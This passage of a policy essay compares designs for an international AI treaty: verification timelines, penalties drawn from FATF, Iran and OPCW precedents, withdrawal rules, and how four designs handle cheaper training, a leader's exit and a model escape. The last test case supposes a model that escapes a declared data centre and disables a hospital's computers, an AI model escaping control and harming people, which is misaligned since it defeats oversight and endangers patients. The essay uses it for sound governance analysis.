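| Stop to chip deliveries | Starts 14 days after the finding | Two thirds to cancel it | Only with enough allies |
| Collective countermeasures | All parties except the accused | Three quarters of those voting | Only with enough allies |

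*Countermeasures* are steps short of force that would normally break a promise to the accused state, such as suspending its trade rights. The other parties reverse them once the state complies.

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets short deadlines for the first steps. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the chemical weapons treaty allows. For stronger responses, the draft requires more agreement for an inspection than for an attack. Inspecting a suspected site needs consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States or China can block it. But any party with credible evidence may sabotage or attack a site as a last resort, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards.

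### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, uses a ladder like this without a treaty. Experts from other countries evaluate each country's laws and how well they work. If a country does badly and then makes too little progress, a regional group drafts an action plan with it. The government commits to the plan, and the country goes on a public "grey list". To leave the list, the country must complete the plan and pass an on-site visit, and the FATF's members then decide by consensus whether to remove it, according to Uganda's financial intelligence authority (FIA, 2025).

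SAMIFIN's *"Black and grey" lists* reports that by October 2024 the FATF had reviewed 137 countries and territories and publicly named 112 of them. Of those 112, 85 (about 76%) had made the required reforms and left the process. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 jurisdictions in June. Four of them came off the list on 30 October, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Going by the commitment dates in FATF's *grey list* (2026), Côte d'Ivoire took two years to get off the list, Bulgaria three and the Democratic Republic of the Congo four. Haiti and Cameroon have missed all their deadlines, and the FATF has only encouraged them to finish.

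The grey list imposes no formal restrictions, and the FATF doesn't ask banks to apply extra checks to listed countries, but many banks and investors reduce their business there anyway. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), studied 89 mostly emerging economies from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Some earlier studies had found little or no effect. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Verastegui Lira, 2026) gives a newer estimate of 1.3 to 2.6% of GDP. Both papers use quarterly GDP, so a country that produces $100 billion a quarter would lose $7.6 billion of inflows in a quarter on the first estimate and $1.3 to $2.6 billion on the second. The lower range is probably safer to plan with, and it is still a large loss from a penalty that no government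 has to vote to impose.

Verastegui Lira also found that only 40 to 70% of the lost inflows return after a country leaves the list. A penalty that outlasts the breach gives governments less reason to reform and is particularly unfair to those that were trying to. In October 2024 the FATF changed its listing criteria to reduce the pressure on the least developed countries (FATF 2024).

A separate "black list" of countries with more serious failings contains Iran, North Korea and Burma. The FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only to apply stricter checks to Burma.

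An AI inspectorate could publish a similar list of countries with unexplained chips. Cloud companies and chip sellers would then have a commercial reason to be careful about doing business there. This could work well against a country that hosts data centres for foreign customers. It would have much less effect on the United States or China, whose companies could train models at home with their own money.

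### Sanctions that return by default

Western negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran knew that Russia or China could veto any new UN sanctions. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, therefore, if a participant in the deal reported serious non-performance, the old sanctions would "snap back" after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a permanent member that was party to the deal could restore the sanctions on its own.

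The United States tried to use the Iran nuclear deal's snapback clause to restore UN sanctions in 2020, but most Security Council members said it had lost the right when it left the deal in 2018. Britain, France and Germany triggered the clause on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the 15 votes, but it needed nine. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

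The snapback procedure worked as its drafters intended, and neither Iran nor its friends could stop it, but the outcome was less impressive. The sanctions returned six years after Iran first exceeded its enrichment limits in 2019. Iran also had a defense, since it had begun exceeding the limits only after the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions. Russia and China called the return of UN sanctions invalid. Iran had already restricted inspections after Israeli and American airstrikes in June, and its foreign minister now said that a recent agreement to restart them was no longer relevant. A snapback clause can prevent a veto, but it can't make other great powers carry out the sanctions or make the accused country let inspectors in.

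### Syria and the inspections nobody requested

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American airstrikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Chemical attacks continued, and in 2017 Russia vetoed an extension for the UN team that was identifying the attackers. In June 2018 the members of the OPCW, which carries out the convention's inspections, got round the veto by voting 82 to 24 to give that job to the OPCW, where no state has a veto.

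In April 2020, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) blamed the Syrian air force for three chemical attacks in March 2017. A year later, OPCW members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation. The penalty came four years after the attacks and didn't visibly change the government's behaviour. Inspectors got much better access only after that government fell in December 2024.

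The convention also lets members request challenge inspections of one another. Wasil and colleagues note that the accused state cannot refuse one. The OPCW's 41-member council can stop an inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Yet no state has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. A request amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. They might well find nothing, because the accused can keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country.

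An AI treaty could keep short-notice inspections from seeming like accusations by making them routine. Scher and colleagues would allow up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If inspectors chose half the sites at random, a visit would no longer imply that anyone suspected a violation.

### Ninety days

Suppose someone in Halvia uses 3,500 of the declared site's 20,000 chips for a prohibited run that lasts 90 days. At 40% of their rated speed, the chips pass the cap of 10^25 FLOP around day 83. Suppose also that anyone who checked the site's records would find the run. The table below uses the filing and review times given earlier for annual and quarterly reports. For continuous monitoring, it assumes that an alarm goes off on day 5, Halvia has five days to explain, inspectors take two days to get inside, and they need about a week to reach a conclusion.

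| | Annual reports | Quarterly declarations | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence arrives | Day 90 to 455 | Day 30 to 120 | Day 5 |
| Experts confirm the breach | Day 180 to 545 | Day 90 to 180 | About day 20 |
| Share of the run finished by then | All | All | 22% |
| What the parties can still do | Penalise Halvia and look for copies | The same, with a fresher trail | Stop the run and seal the saved weights |

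The ranges depend on when in the reporting period the run starts. Experts working from quarterly declarations confirm the breach no earlier than the day the run ends. An automatic check when the figures arrive could give a warning as early as day 30, but only if the run began just before the end of a quarter.

A few days matter because a finished model is just a file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Someone could copy it to a portable drive, or send it over a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second in about 13 minutes. Inspectors could watch Syria's chemicals leave on ships, but they could never be sure that Halvia had deleted its last copy. Daley writes that a regime that catches a run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Even a run stopped on day 80 leaves saved weights that are nearly as useful as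 the finished model. (A late finding still has some value, because Halvia needs chips to use the model widely and the other parties can stop selling it more.)

The deadline also tightens during a long pause because computing power keeps growing. In Gan's example, the time a cheating follower would need to catch up with a paused leader falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. A confirmed finding based on annual reports can take 18 months, which could be too late from the start. One based on quarterly declarations takes up to six months, which would be soon enough at first but could be too late after two years.

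### When the penalty is a new race

If no other penalty exists, the main threat against a cheater is that the other side will restart its own programme, as in the verification-only agreements that *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes.

In Gan's example, carrying out that threat doubles the chance of catastrophe, from 20% if only the cheater advances to 40% if both do. The government that kept its promise still does better by restarting, because it gets 1.0 units of value instead of 0.6. But with the paper's formula and other numbers unchanged, restarting stops being worthwhile once that government values survival, apart from who controls AI, three times as much as in the example. The governments most worried about AI may therefore make the least believable threats, and a cheater could take advantage of that.

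A threat that deters most cheating also would not stop a determined cheater. In the same example, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unattractive at the start of a pause. Even if the two countries bought as much monitoring as they were willing to pay for, a secret advance would succeed about half the time. These figures come from invented payoffs, but they support having penalties that are milder than a new race and take effect sooner.

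### What the parties can agree in advance

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest revoking computing licences, making chips deactivate themselves and restricting trade. Baker and colleagues add milder steps for ambiguous evidence, from a request for clarification to a temporary pause of the suspect cluster. For the 90-day run, the parties could settle these steps before anyone cheats:

- After an alarm that the operator can't explain within a day, the chips concerned stop for up to ten days, and the operator preserves all logs and saved weights.
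- If Halvia's explanation fails, inspectors enter within 24 hours.
- If the experts confirm a breach, the training licence lapses, inspectors seal the weights, and chip deliveries stop until Halvia has carried out an action plan.

The early pause matters most because Halvia could reach the cap in two weeks using all 20,000 of its chips, and inspectors who arrived on day 20 would find the model already finished. Chips that switch themselves off without a renewed licence are years away from general use, but inspectors at a declared site can cut the power.

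*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a different kind of advance commitment, in which states build AI agents that refuse any instruction that would breach a chosen treaty. An agent that managed Halvia's data centre would refuse to start an undeclared run. The idea might help honest governments control their own agencies, but a government that wanted to cheat could use a different agent.

### False accusations

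Many alarms will be false. Suppose inspectors monitor 100 sites and one of them cheats this year. If the system catches a cheat 90% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of honest sites, it will produce an average of 0.9 true alarms and about five false ones, so only about 15% of alarms will be real. An alarm therefore justifies pausing some chips for ten days and politely asking the party to explain, but it is far too weak to justify sanctions.

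Governments can also make accusations that suit them. UN inspectors carried out more than 700 inspections in Iraq and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. The United States led an invasion in March 2003 anyway, and its own search afterwards found none either. An AI treaty should let the accused see and answer the evidence, have experts from uninvolved countries decide whether a breach occurred, and compensate operators for pauses that turn out to be mistakes. The chemical weapons treaty also allows its council to charge a state for an abusive inspection request, which seems worth copying if the charge is too small to deter honest accusers.

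### When the accused is a great power

The IAEA can report a violation, but only the Security Council can order sanctions. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that states with a veto can shield themselves and their allies. Bodies without a veto do slightly better. The FATF blacklisted Russia in 2000, and Russia passed a money-laundering law and got off the list in 2002. After the invasion of Ukraine, the FATF suspended Russia's membership but put it on neither its blacklist nor its grey list, despite Ukrainian requests. In 2023, the OPCW's members did not re-elect Russia to its council. The suspension and the lost seat embarrassed Russia but did not force it to do anything.

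A great power can also disable a procedure that it can't veto. World Trade Organization rulings stand unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. The United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges until, in December 2019, too few were left to hear cases. A country that loses a case can now leave it unresolved by filing an appeal that no one can hear. An AI treaty should therefore keep a reserve list of experts and let existing panel members stay until someone replaces them.

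No vote will force the United States or China to stop a training run, but each can restrict exports the other needs, such as advanced chips from the United States and rare earths, which chipmakers use, from China. China announced rare earth controls in October 2025, then suspended them in a trade truce a few weeks later. The two governments could agree in advance to respond to a breach with measured steps, such as suspending market access, which Daley suggests, before either resumes training. That would let them handle a dispute without ending the treaty, though it would hardly deter a government that expected to win the race within months.

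### Leaving instead of cheating

A state that plans to break the cap can avoid a finding by withdrawing first, as Canada did under Kyoto. In March 1993, North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it was leaving the NPT, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it needed only one more day of notice to leave. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Finke notes that the UN still doesn't recognise the withdrawal, though its refusal has made no practical difference to North Korea's weapons.

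Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawing from an AI agreement, which is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Members could then leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider that suddenly started building one. Scher and colleagues worry instead about the state that leaves, so they want twelve months' notice and would make that state remove or disable its large chip clusters before it goes.

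Both notice periods are long enough for a 90-day training run, so the caps and inspections have to continue until the last day, and a breach during the notice period should count like any other. The disarmament rule is logical, because a government that had given up its chips would have lost its main reason to leave, but it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing accepting it. Scher and colleagues mention an alternative, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that can permanently shut off each other's clusters. In a crisis, each side might want to press its switch first.

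### The danger of force

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governors voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Israel had prepared the attack long before the vote. Even so, any government that expects an attack to follow a finding of breach has a strong reason to keep inspectors out. The strikes also left the agency unable to account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in the months that followed.

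Scher and colleagues want their treaty to mention force explicitly. They argue that clear warnings deter better, and that written rules can limit an attack's purpose and require it to end once the danger has passed. Their draft also asks members not to treat a measured attack as aggression. Members might honour that after a strike on a small country that both great powers oppose, but they are very unlikely to if the United States strikes a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, as both are nuclear-armed states.

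Some strategists would rely on threats of sabotage without a treaty. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each power would sabotage any rival that came close to dominant AI, and the threat would deter them all from trying. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that this works only if the main governments already believe in it, and that one of them may misunderstand it. The paper also notes that an unrestrained race raises the risk of escalation, which is a fair objection to the view that having no enforcement is the safe choice.

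### Should the parties agree on coercion beforehand?

The main reason to agree on penalties in advance is speed. Syria's penalty took four years and Iran's took six, while the prohibited training run takes 90 days. Governments that have to negotiate a response after an alarm will still be discussing the wording when the model is finished. A known penalty also deters better than a vague one, and the accused party knows exactly what it has to do to get the penalty lifted.

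Automatic penalties, however, punish mistakes as well as deliberate breaches. They may also drive an accused party to expel inspectors, and every coercive clause gives a hesitant government another reason not to sign. On Chayes and Chayes's view, most breaches will be late forms and misread rules, which don't call for coercion.

These objections are much stronger against sanctions and force than against a short pause. If a ten-day stop turns out to be a mistake, Halvia loses some computing time and gets compensation, whereas nobody can recall a copied model. The parties should therefore make the pause automatic, stop chip deliveries by default after an expert finding, and require a vote for anything harsher. It is better to leave force out of the text, because including it would add little to what states already claim as self-defence and could drive away the members the treaty needs most.

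## Compare four complete designs for advanced AI

A target, a legal form and a set of checks can each look sensible and still fail together. For example, a strict cap achieves little if inspectors arrive after the model is finished. The four complete packages in the table cover most of the range of proposals. Three follow published designs, but the G20 package is partly invented. Britain has published four guardrails for its Manchester Compact but no mechanism for implementing them, so the table assumes ordinary pledge and review.

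| | G20 pledges | Reciprocal warning | Conditional treaty | Binding halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Each state's own pledges under four guardrails | No undeclared training run above a compute threshold | No development that safety institutes judge too risky | No training above 10^24 FLOP |
| Members | The G20 | The United States and China | Open, but must include both | Nearly all states, led by both |
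| Legal form | Political commitment | Agreement between two states, backed by national laws | Treaty | Treaty |
| Reports | A common form every six months | A declaration before each large run | Cloud companies' records and developers' evidence | Plans for each run above 10^22 FLOP; chip lists every 90 days |
| Checks | Experts redo the sums | A joint secretariat compares records with chip counts | Institutes test models; auditors examine companies | Resident inspectors, chip monitoring, interviews with researchers |
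| Review | Yearly summit | No fixed date | Institutes revise the threshold | Conference every three years, with emergency changes between |
| Response to breach | Criticism | Steps agreed in advance, such as suspending market access | The state pauses the model | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |

### Pledges among the G20

In the hypothetical design, each government turns the four guardrails set out by the Prime Minister's Office into promises with a number and a date. Britain might promise that, by mid-2028, outsiders will test every frontier model before release. Brazil might promise to pass on reports of serious incidents within 72 hours. Drafters would have the most trouble with the guardrail on keeping AI a force for good, since nobody can measure it.

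The British government argues that nations need to agree on such guardrails before AI starts to improve itself without human direction. It has also offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which would help governments that have no one who can test a frontier model.

Under this plan, a state can pledge whatever it was going to do anyway. The plan also needs the United States and China, as Chatham House points out. Supporters can reply that both already belong to the G20, and that a promise each government writes for itself may be the only kind both will accept soon. That is a good reason to expect governments to sign, but it doesn't show that they would behave differently afterwards. The reporting form might matter more than the pledges. If Washington and Beijing filled in the entries for chips and training runs, other governments would learn something new even if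 both pledges were weak.

### Warning without a cap

In Daley's reference case, the United States and China can train any model, as long as they declare each training run above a size threshold in advance and let monitors watch it. An undeclared run above the threshold is a breach, even if the model is harmless. National laws require AI companies, cloud providers and data-centre operators to keep records that show any tampering. A secretariat that both governments control compares these records with chip inventories and asks for supervised access to a site when the evidence suggests a breach.

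Daley claims only that warning is useful, because it makes surprises less harmful without requiring either side to stop. Suppose a company declares a 90-day training run two weeks before it starts. Today, a rival government might learn of the model on the day of its release. With the declaration, it would get 104 days' notice, though it still wouldn't know what the model could do.

The best objection, which Daley raises, is that if a large enough lead in AI brings lasting dominance, the leader wants to hide its progress from its rival and has no reason to join. Daley answers that both sides gain from warning if neither expects a small lead to last and if a panicked effort to catch up would do more harm than secrecy does good. The leader would also find out whether the follower was about to overtake it. This answer is fair, but it depends on a belief about AI that the leader may not share,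 and monitoring won't change its mind. Daley also doesn't offer the two-state version as a blueprint. A real agreement would need help from other countries that host chips and cloud services.

### A pause when testers object

In the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, a state must pause any model that the safety institutes judge too risky. The institutes also set and revise the compute threshold and decide how to calculate it. They or other public bodies test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its internal workings. Accredited private firms audit the developer's security and management. Cloud companies verify their customers' identities and report how much computing each customer buys.

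The treaty would ideally cover military as well as commercial models, and it has no exemption for an international laboratory. Several earlier proposals would let a joint laboratory build models that nobody else may build, which would protect against a race but not against an accident in the laboratory.

Scholefield and colleagues argue that governments could start much of this now. The British and American institutes have already jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and companies in other dangerous industries routinely accept security audits.

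The whole design depends on a judgement nobody knows how to make reliably, and the proposal doesn't even define an unacceptable risk. The institutes would also have to trust one another's results, because each may get deep access only to models built in its own country. China would be relying on an American agency's verdict on an American company, and the United States on a Chinese agency's verdict on a Chinese company. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, only five organisations that did similar work between them. Local officials could also protect a favoured company. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, some local governments under-reported pollution until the central government sent its own inspectors.

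Defenders can answer the first problem better than the second. The institutes may require a safety case, a structured argument from the developer that the risk is below a set level, and a developer that can't make that argument cannot proceed. Imperfect outside tests are also better than letting a company judge itself. But the joint British and American tests involved two close allies, so they provide little evidence about whether rivals would accept each other's findings.

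### A binding halt

The draft by Scher and colleagues has the most complete institutions of the four designs. An Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, sets policy and pays the regular budget. Below it, a technical body has divisions for tracking chips, checking their use and controlling research. The council appoints the head of this body for a four-year term, renewable once, and can dismiss them.

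Members have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites. After that, they need approval to move chips and must ask at least 14 days ahead. A developer planning a run between the two thresholds submits its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. The run can't begin until an American and a Chinese inspector at the site have both approved it in writing. The technical body also sorts research that could bring superintelligence closer into work governments must monitor and work they must ban. The agreement has no end date, but governments might lift it once researchers had a several-year record of solving the problem of making AI do what people intend.

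Scher and colleagues believe this draft would have been technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it in late 2025. They warned that progress could weaken it, and this has happened. The draft concentrates on training because the models of August 2025 didn't seem able to speed up AI research much. OpenAI estimates that its agents can now do nearly half of the company's shorter research tasks unaided. If models like these can substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control how people use them, which Scher and colleagues say would require more invasive measures.

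The research ban is hard to enforce because a few people with a new idea might need only ordinary computers, whereas a large training run needs a building full of chips. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) called verification of the ban one of the plan's weak points.

The best reply is that few people can do this research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview them, track where they work and protect those who report violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) starts from the draft and examines how inspectors could check such a ban. It leaves open which research to restrict, which is probably what governments would fight over hardest.

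Critics also worry about giving states this much power over researchers and computers. Scher and colleagues accept the risk but think the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. That comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the surveillance would begin long before it brought any benefit.

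The consolidated sites would be easier to disable in a crisis, and Scher and colleagues think governments could probably shut down data centres without much collateral damage. But Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, describes how strikes on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, transport and logistics in countries that had no part in the fighting. Keeping AI chips apart from ordinary computers would help, but the draft recommends this without strictly requiring it.

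Another problem is that the political will for a halt does not exist, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge in the draft. They say neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to one, but they expect that leaders who understood the danger would act. They may be right, but any treaty looks feasible if we assume that leaders already share the views behind it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds a related gap in the book that inspired the draft. The book argues at length that superintelligence would be catastrophic, but argues far less fully that a treaty is the best remedy or that governments must adopt it now. Scher and colleagues argue more fully for acting quickly, since chips spread and dangerous models are harder to control once they exist.

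### If training suddenly gets ten times cheaper

Suppose the warning agreement and the conditional treaty both have a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and a company finds a method that cuts training compute tenfold and keeps it secret. A model that would have taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train now takes 5 × 10^24, half the threshold.

The G20 governments would probably find out when the company released a surprisingly good model. Each could then change its own pledge, or not.

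Under the warning agreement, the company no longer has to declare the run. The secretariat might notice that the company had stopped making declarations while its chips stayed busy, but the company could say the chips were serving customers. Daley recognises that an efficient run can comply with the rules and still produce the surprise they were meant to prevent. The two governments could lower the threshold, but the government whose company had the secret would have a strong reason to stall.

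The conditional treaty does better if the company already has other models under oversight. Institute staff examining those models might discover the method within weeks, and since the institutes control the threshold, they could lower it without waiting for diplomats. They would probably miss the method at a small company that had never crossed the threshold.

The halt has the strongest defence. A run above 10^22 FLOP may use only approved techniques, so inspectors reading the code should spot a new one and refuse permission. The head of the technical body could also cut the thresholds the same day, although either council member could end the cut after 30 days. The danger then comes from people who train without permission. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would need about eight years to do the arithmetic that went into DeepSeek-R1. After a tenfold gain, they would need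 under ten months. That run would be illegal, but the chips could legally be kept in an unmonitored office, and inspectors might learn of the run only from an informant.

### If the leader leaves

Now suppose the United States, which currently leads, announces that it is withdrawing. Every regime notices at once, and none has a good response.

The G20 could continue without the United States, but most of the world's AI computing power is under American control, so the remaining reports would leave out most of the information people wanted.

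A warning agreement with two members ends if either withdraws. If the United States withdrew, the announcement would itself be a warning to China. China would also keep the records it had already received, so it would have a fair idea of American capacity on the day the reports stopped. Daley's reference case sets no notice period, and a drafter would want to add one.

The other members of the conditional treaty would lose the American institute's test results, but they could still keep untested American models out of their markets. A company that sells heavily in Europe and Japan might then keep accepting tests that its own government no longer required. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and the sharing of AI's benefits the two most promising incentives. Restricting market access is useful pressure, but it wouldn't affect a model that the American military built for its own use.

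The halt is much tougher on paper. A state can leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, wording that Finke also quotes from the START treaty. The draft requires twelve months' notice, twice as long as START did, and the removal or disabling of large chip clusters. But a council member would keep its powers during those twelve months, so the United States could veto an inspection of its own secret project while it prepared to leave. After it left, China would be the only council member, and the regular budget would have one contributor instead of two. Adding other members to the council before a crisis would fix both of those problems. Suspending a state's veto as soon as it gives notice would prevent it from blocking inspections while it prepares to leave, if Washington and Beijing accepted the clause.

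A fixed term might make a leader less likely to withdraw, because a government that expects to renegotiate can wait for the term to end. START, for example, was to run for 15 years, with five-year extensions. But a short term also gives a cheating government a date to prepare for.

### If a model escapes from a declared site

In the last test case, a model being examined at a declared data centre gets onto the internet and disables the computers of a hospital in another country. Engineers stop it after six hours but can't be sure that no copy survives.

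Under the G20 design, if the host government had pledged to report incidents within 72 hours, an official notice would arrive by the third day, after the hospital had already noticed the incident. The hospital's government could ask for an explanation and for the institute's help, but couldn't demand to see the site.

The warning agreement's monitors might see odd network traffic within hours, but the secretariat could not ask for access. It needs evidence of non-compliance, and the company broke no rule because it had declared the run. If the hospital was in the rival country, that government might mistake the accident for an attack. The incident channel that the American and Chinese presidents agreed on in September is limited, but it would be more useful than the monitoring. A drafter could easily fix the access rule by adding a clause that treats a serious incident as grounds for access.

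This event suits the conditional treaty best. The institute has experts who already know the model, and if they judge the risk unacceptable, the state must pause its development, possibly within days. But the institute closest to the model will usually belong to the host country, so the hospital's government has to trust it. A pause also can't retrieve a copy of the model that has already got out.

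Under the halt, if the model was still in training, the technical body could stop that run and every similar one. But the agreement lets people keep using existing models, and its rules for checking chips are meant to catch prohibited training. The draft gives nobody a clear power to withdraw an existing model because it attacked a hospital. That omission matters more now than when Scher and colleagues wrote, because the best available models are far more capable than those of 2025.

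| Design | Tenfold gain in efficiency | Leader withdraws | Escape from a declared site |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 pledges | Noticed on release; states may revise their pledges | Noticed at once; others continue with poorer data | Official notice by day three; questions only |
| Reciprocal warning | Perhaps noticed on release; both states must agree to a lower threshold | Noticed at once; agreement ends | Perhaps noticed within hours; no right to act |
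| Conditional treaty | Perhaps noticed within weeks at a supervised company; institutes lower the threshold | Noticed at once; members shut out untested models | Noticed within hours or days; host state must pause the model |
| Binding halt | Noticed before a monitored run starts, perhaps never elsewhere; emergency cut for 30 days | Twelve months' notice; removal of chips, if the state obeys | Noticed within hours; training stops, but powers over older models are unclear |

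On these tests, the conditional treaty looks like the best single design, mainly because the people who find a problem can also change the threshold. Adding the halt's chip register and a rule that lowers the threshold on a schedule would improve it. But it needs American and Chinese consent as much as the halt does, and neither government has agreed yet.

### Does soft reporting lead to limits or delay them?

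Most people who want a treaty accept that governments will begin with something weaker. The argument is over whether the weaker step helps.

Scher and colleagues outline a path with five stages. The United States and China start by issuing a joint declaration and sharing limited information about chips. In the second stage, they give each other confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and advance notice of large training runs. In the third, they negotiate the limits and test ways of checking them. The full agreement takes effect in the fourth, and the fifth is the long work of making superintelligence safe. The second stage closely resembles Daley's warning agreement, and the G20 pledges would fit into the first two. The four designs could therefore be steps on one path. But Scher and colleagues call the scenario hypothetical and give no dates, so a government could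 stay in the second stage for a decade.

Early steps are likely to help because testers need practice and governments need to find out whether their figures are comparable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) recommends bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as an important first step. It also notes that plans for an international AI agency or monopoly face some of the obstacles that defeated similar plans for atomic energy. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once international controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first. Exchanging reports on the same day avoids that kind of dispute over sequence, at least at the start.

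Early reporting could also create the political will that the halt lacks. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that the public and governments may act only after concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents and citizens to be able to report them too. Burnham's announcement, which cited a recent attack on Britain's welfare department that AI tools may have enabled, fits this pattern.

The main argument against waiting is that a fixed compute cap becomes weaker as training becomes more efficient. Suppose governments spend 2027 agreeing on a compact, take two years to complete two rounds of reports, and need two more to negotiate and ratify a treaty. The treaty takes effect at the start of 2032. If training efficiency triples every year until then, developers will be able to stay under a cap of 10^24 FLOP while training a model that would take about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, nearly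 half the compute that xAI used for Grok 4.

A long preparation also makes a later pause harder to maintain. Gan examines Plan A, a proposal in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, training takes place only in audited clusters and research is open to inspection. But in Gan's worked example, where a pause becomes harder to maintain as computing power grows, even the version with cheaper monitoring lasted only about half as long as Plan A's pause. Because the inputs are assumptions, this doesn't refute the plan, but it suggests that Plan A would need limits on new chips as well as on training.

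Talks on non-binding international commitments can also delay binding rules at home. Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight. In every design except the G20 pledges, states need laws that make companies hand over records, and even the pledges would work better with them. A government might reasonably fear that acting alone would drive companies abroad, but Britain could pass a narrow reporting law now and leave limits to the G20.

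Stauffacher offers the most sensible solution, which is to do both at once. Countries would start building common tests and incident reports now, while negotiating a narrow binding agreement on loss of control and on biological, cyber and military misuse. The agreement would cover only models trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP that also showed abilities well beyond earlier ones. Poorer countries would get access to open models and shared computing under the same deal, an offer Stauffacher warns will be credible only if it is "real, funded, and early". The narrow scope should make agreement easier, but a threshold that high would miss the efficient model in the first test unless the parties revised it quickly.

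Stauffacher uses banking regulation as a precedent. After the 2008 crisis, governments agreed on extra rules for the few banks whose failure could bring down the whole system, and left other banks to national regulators. This is a good model for scope, but its timing is worrying because governments agreed on the rules only after the crisis.

Any soft step can be judged by whether inspectors could use its results on the first day of a treaty. A chip register, a shared definition of training compute and a team of American and Chinese testers who have worked together would all pass this test, but another declaration of principles would not. Governments that can agree only on reporting should therefore start by reporting what inspectors could use, and open talks on the limits in the same year, before they know how well the reporting works.
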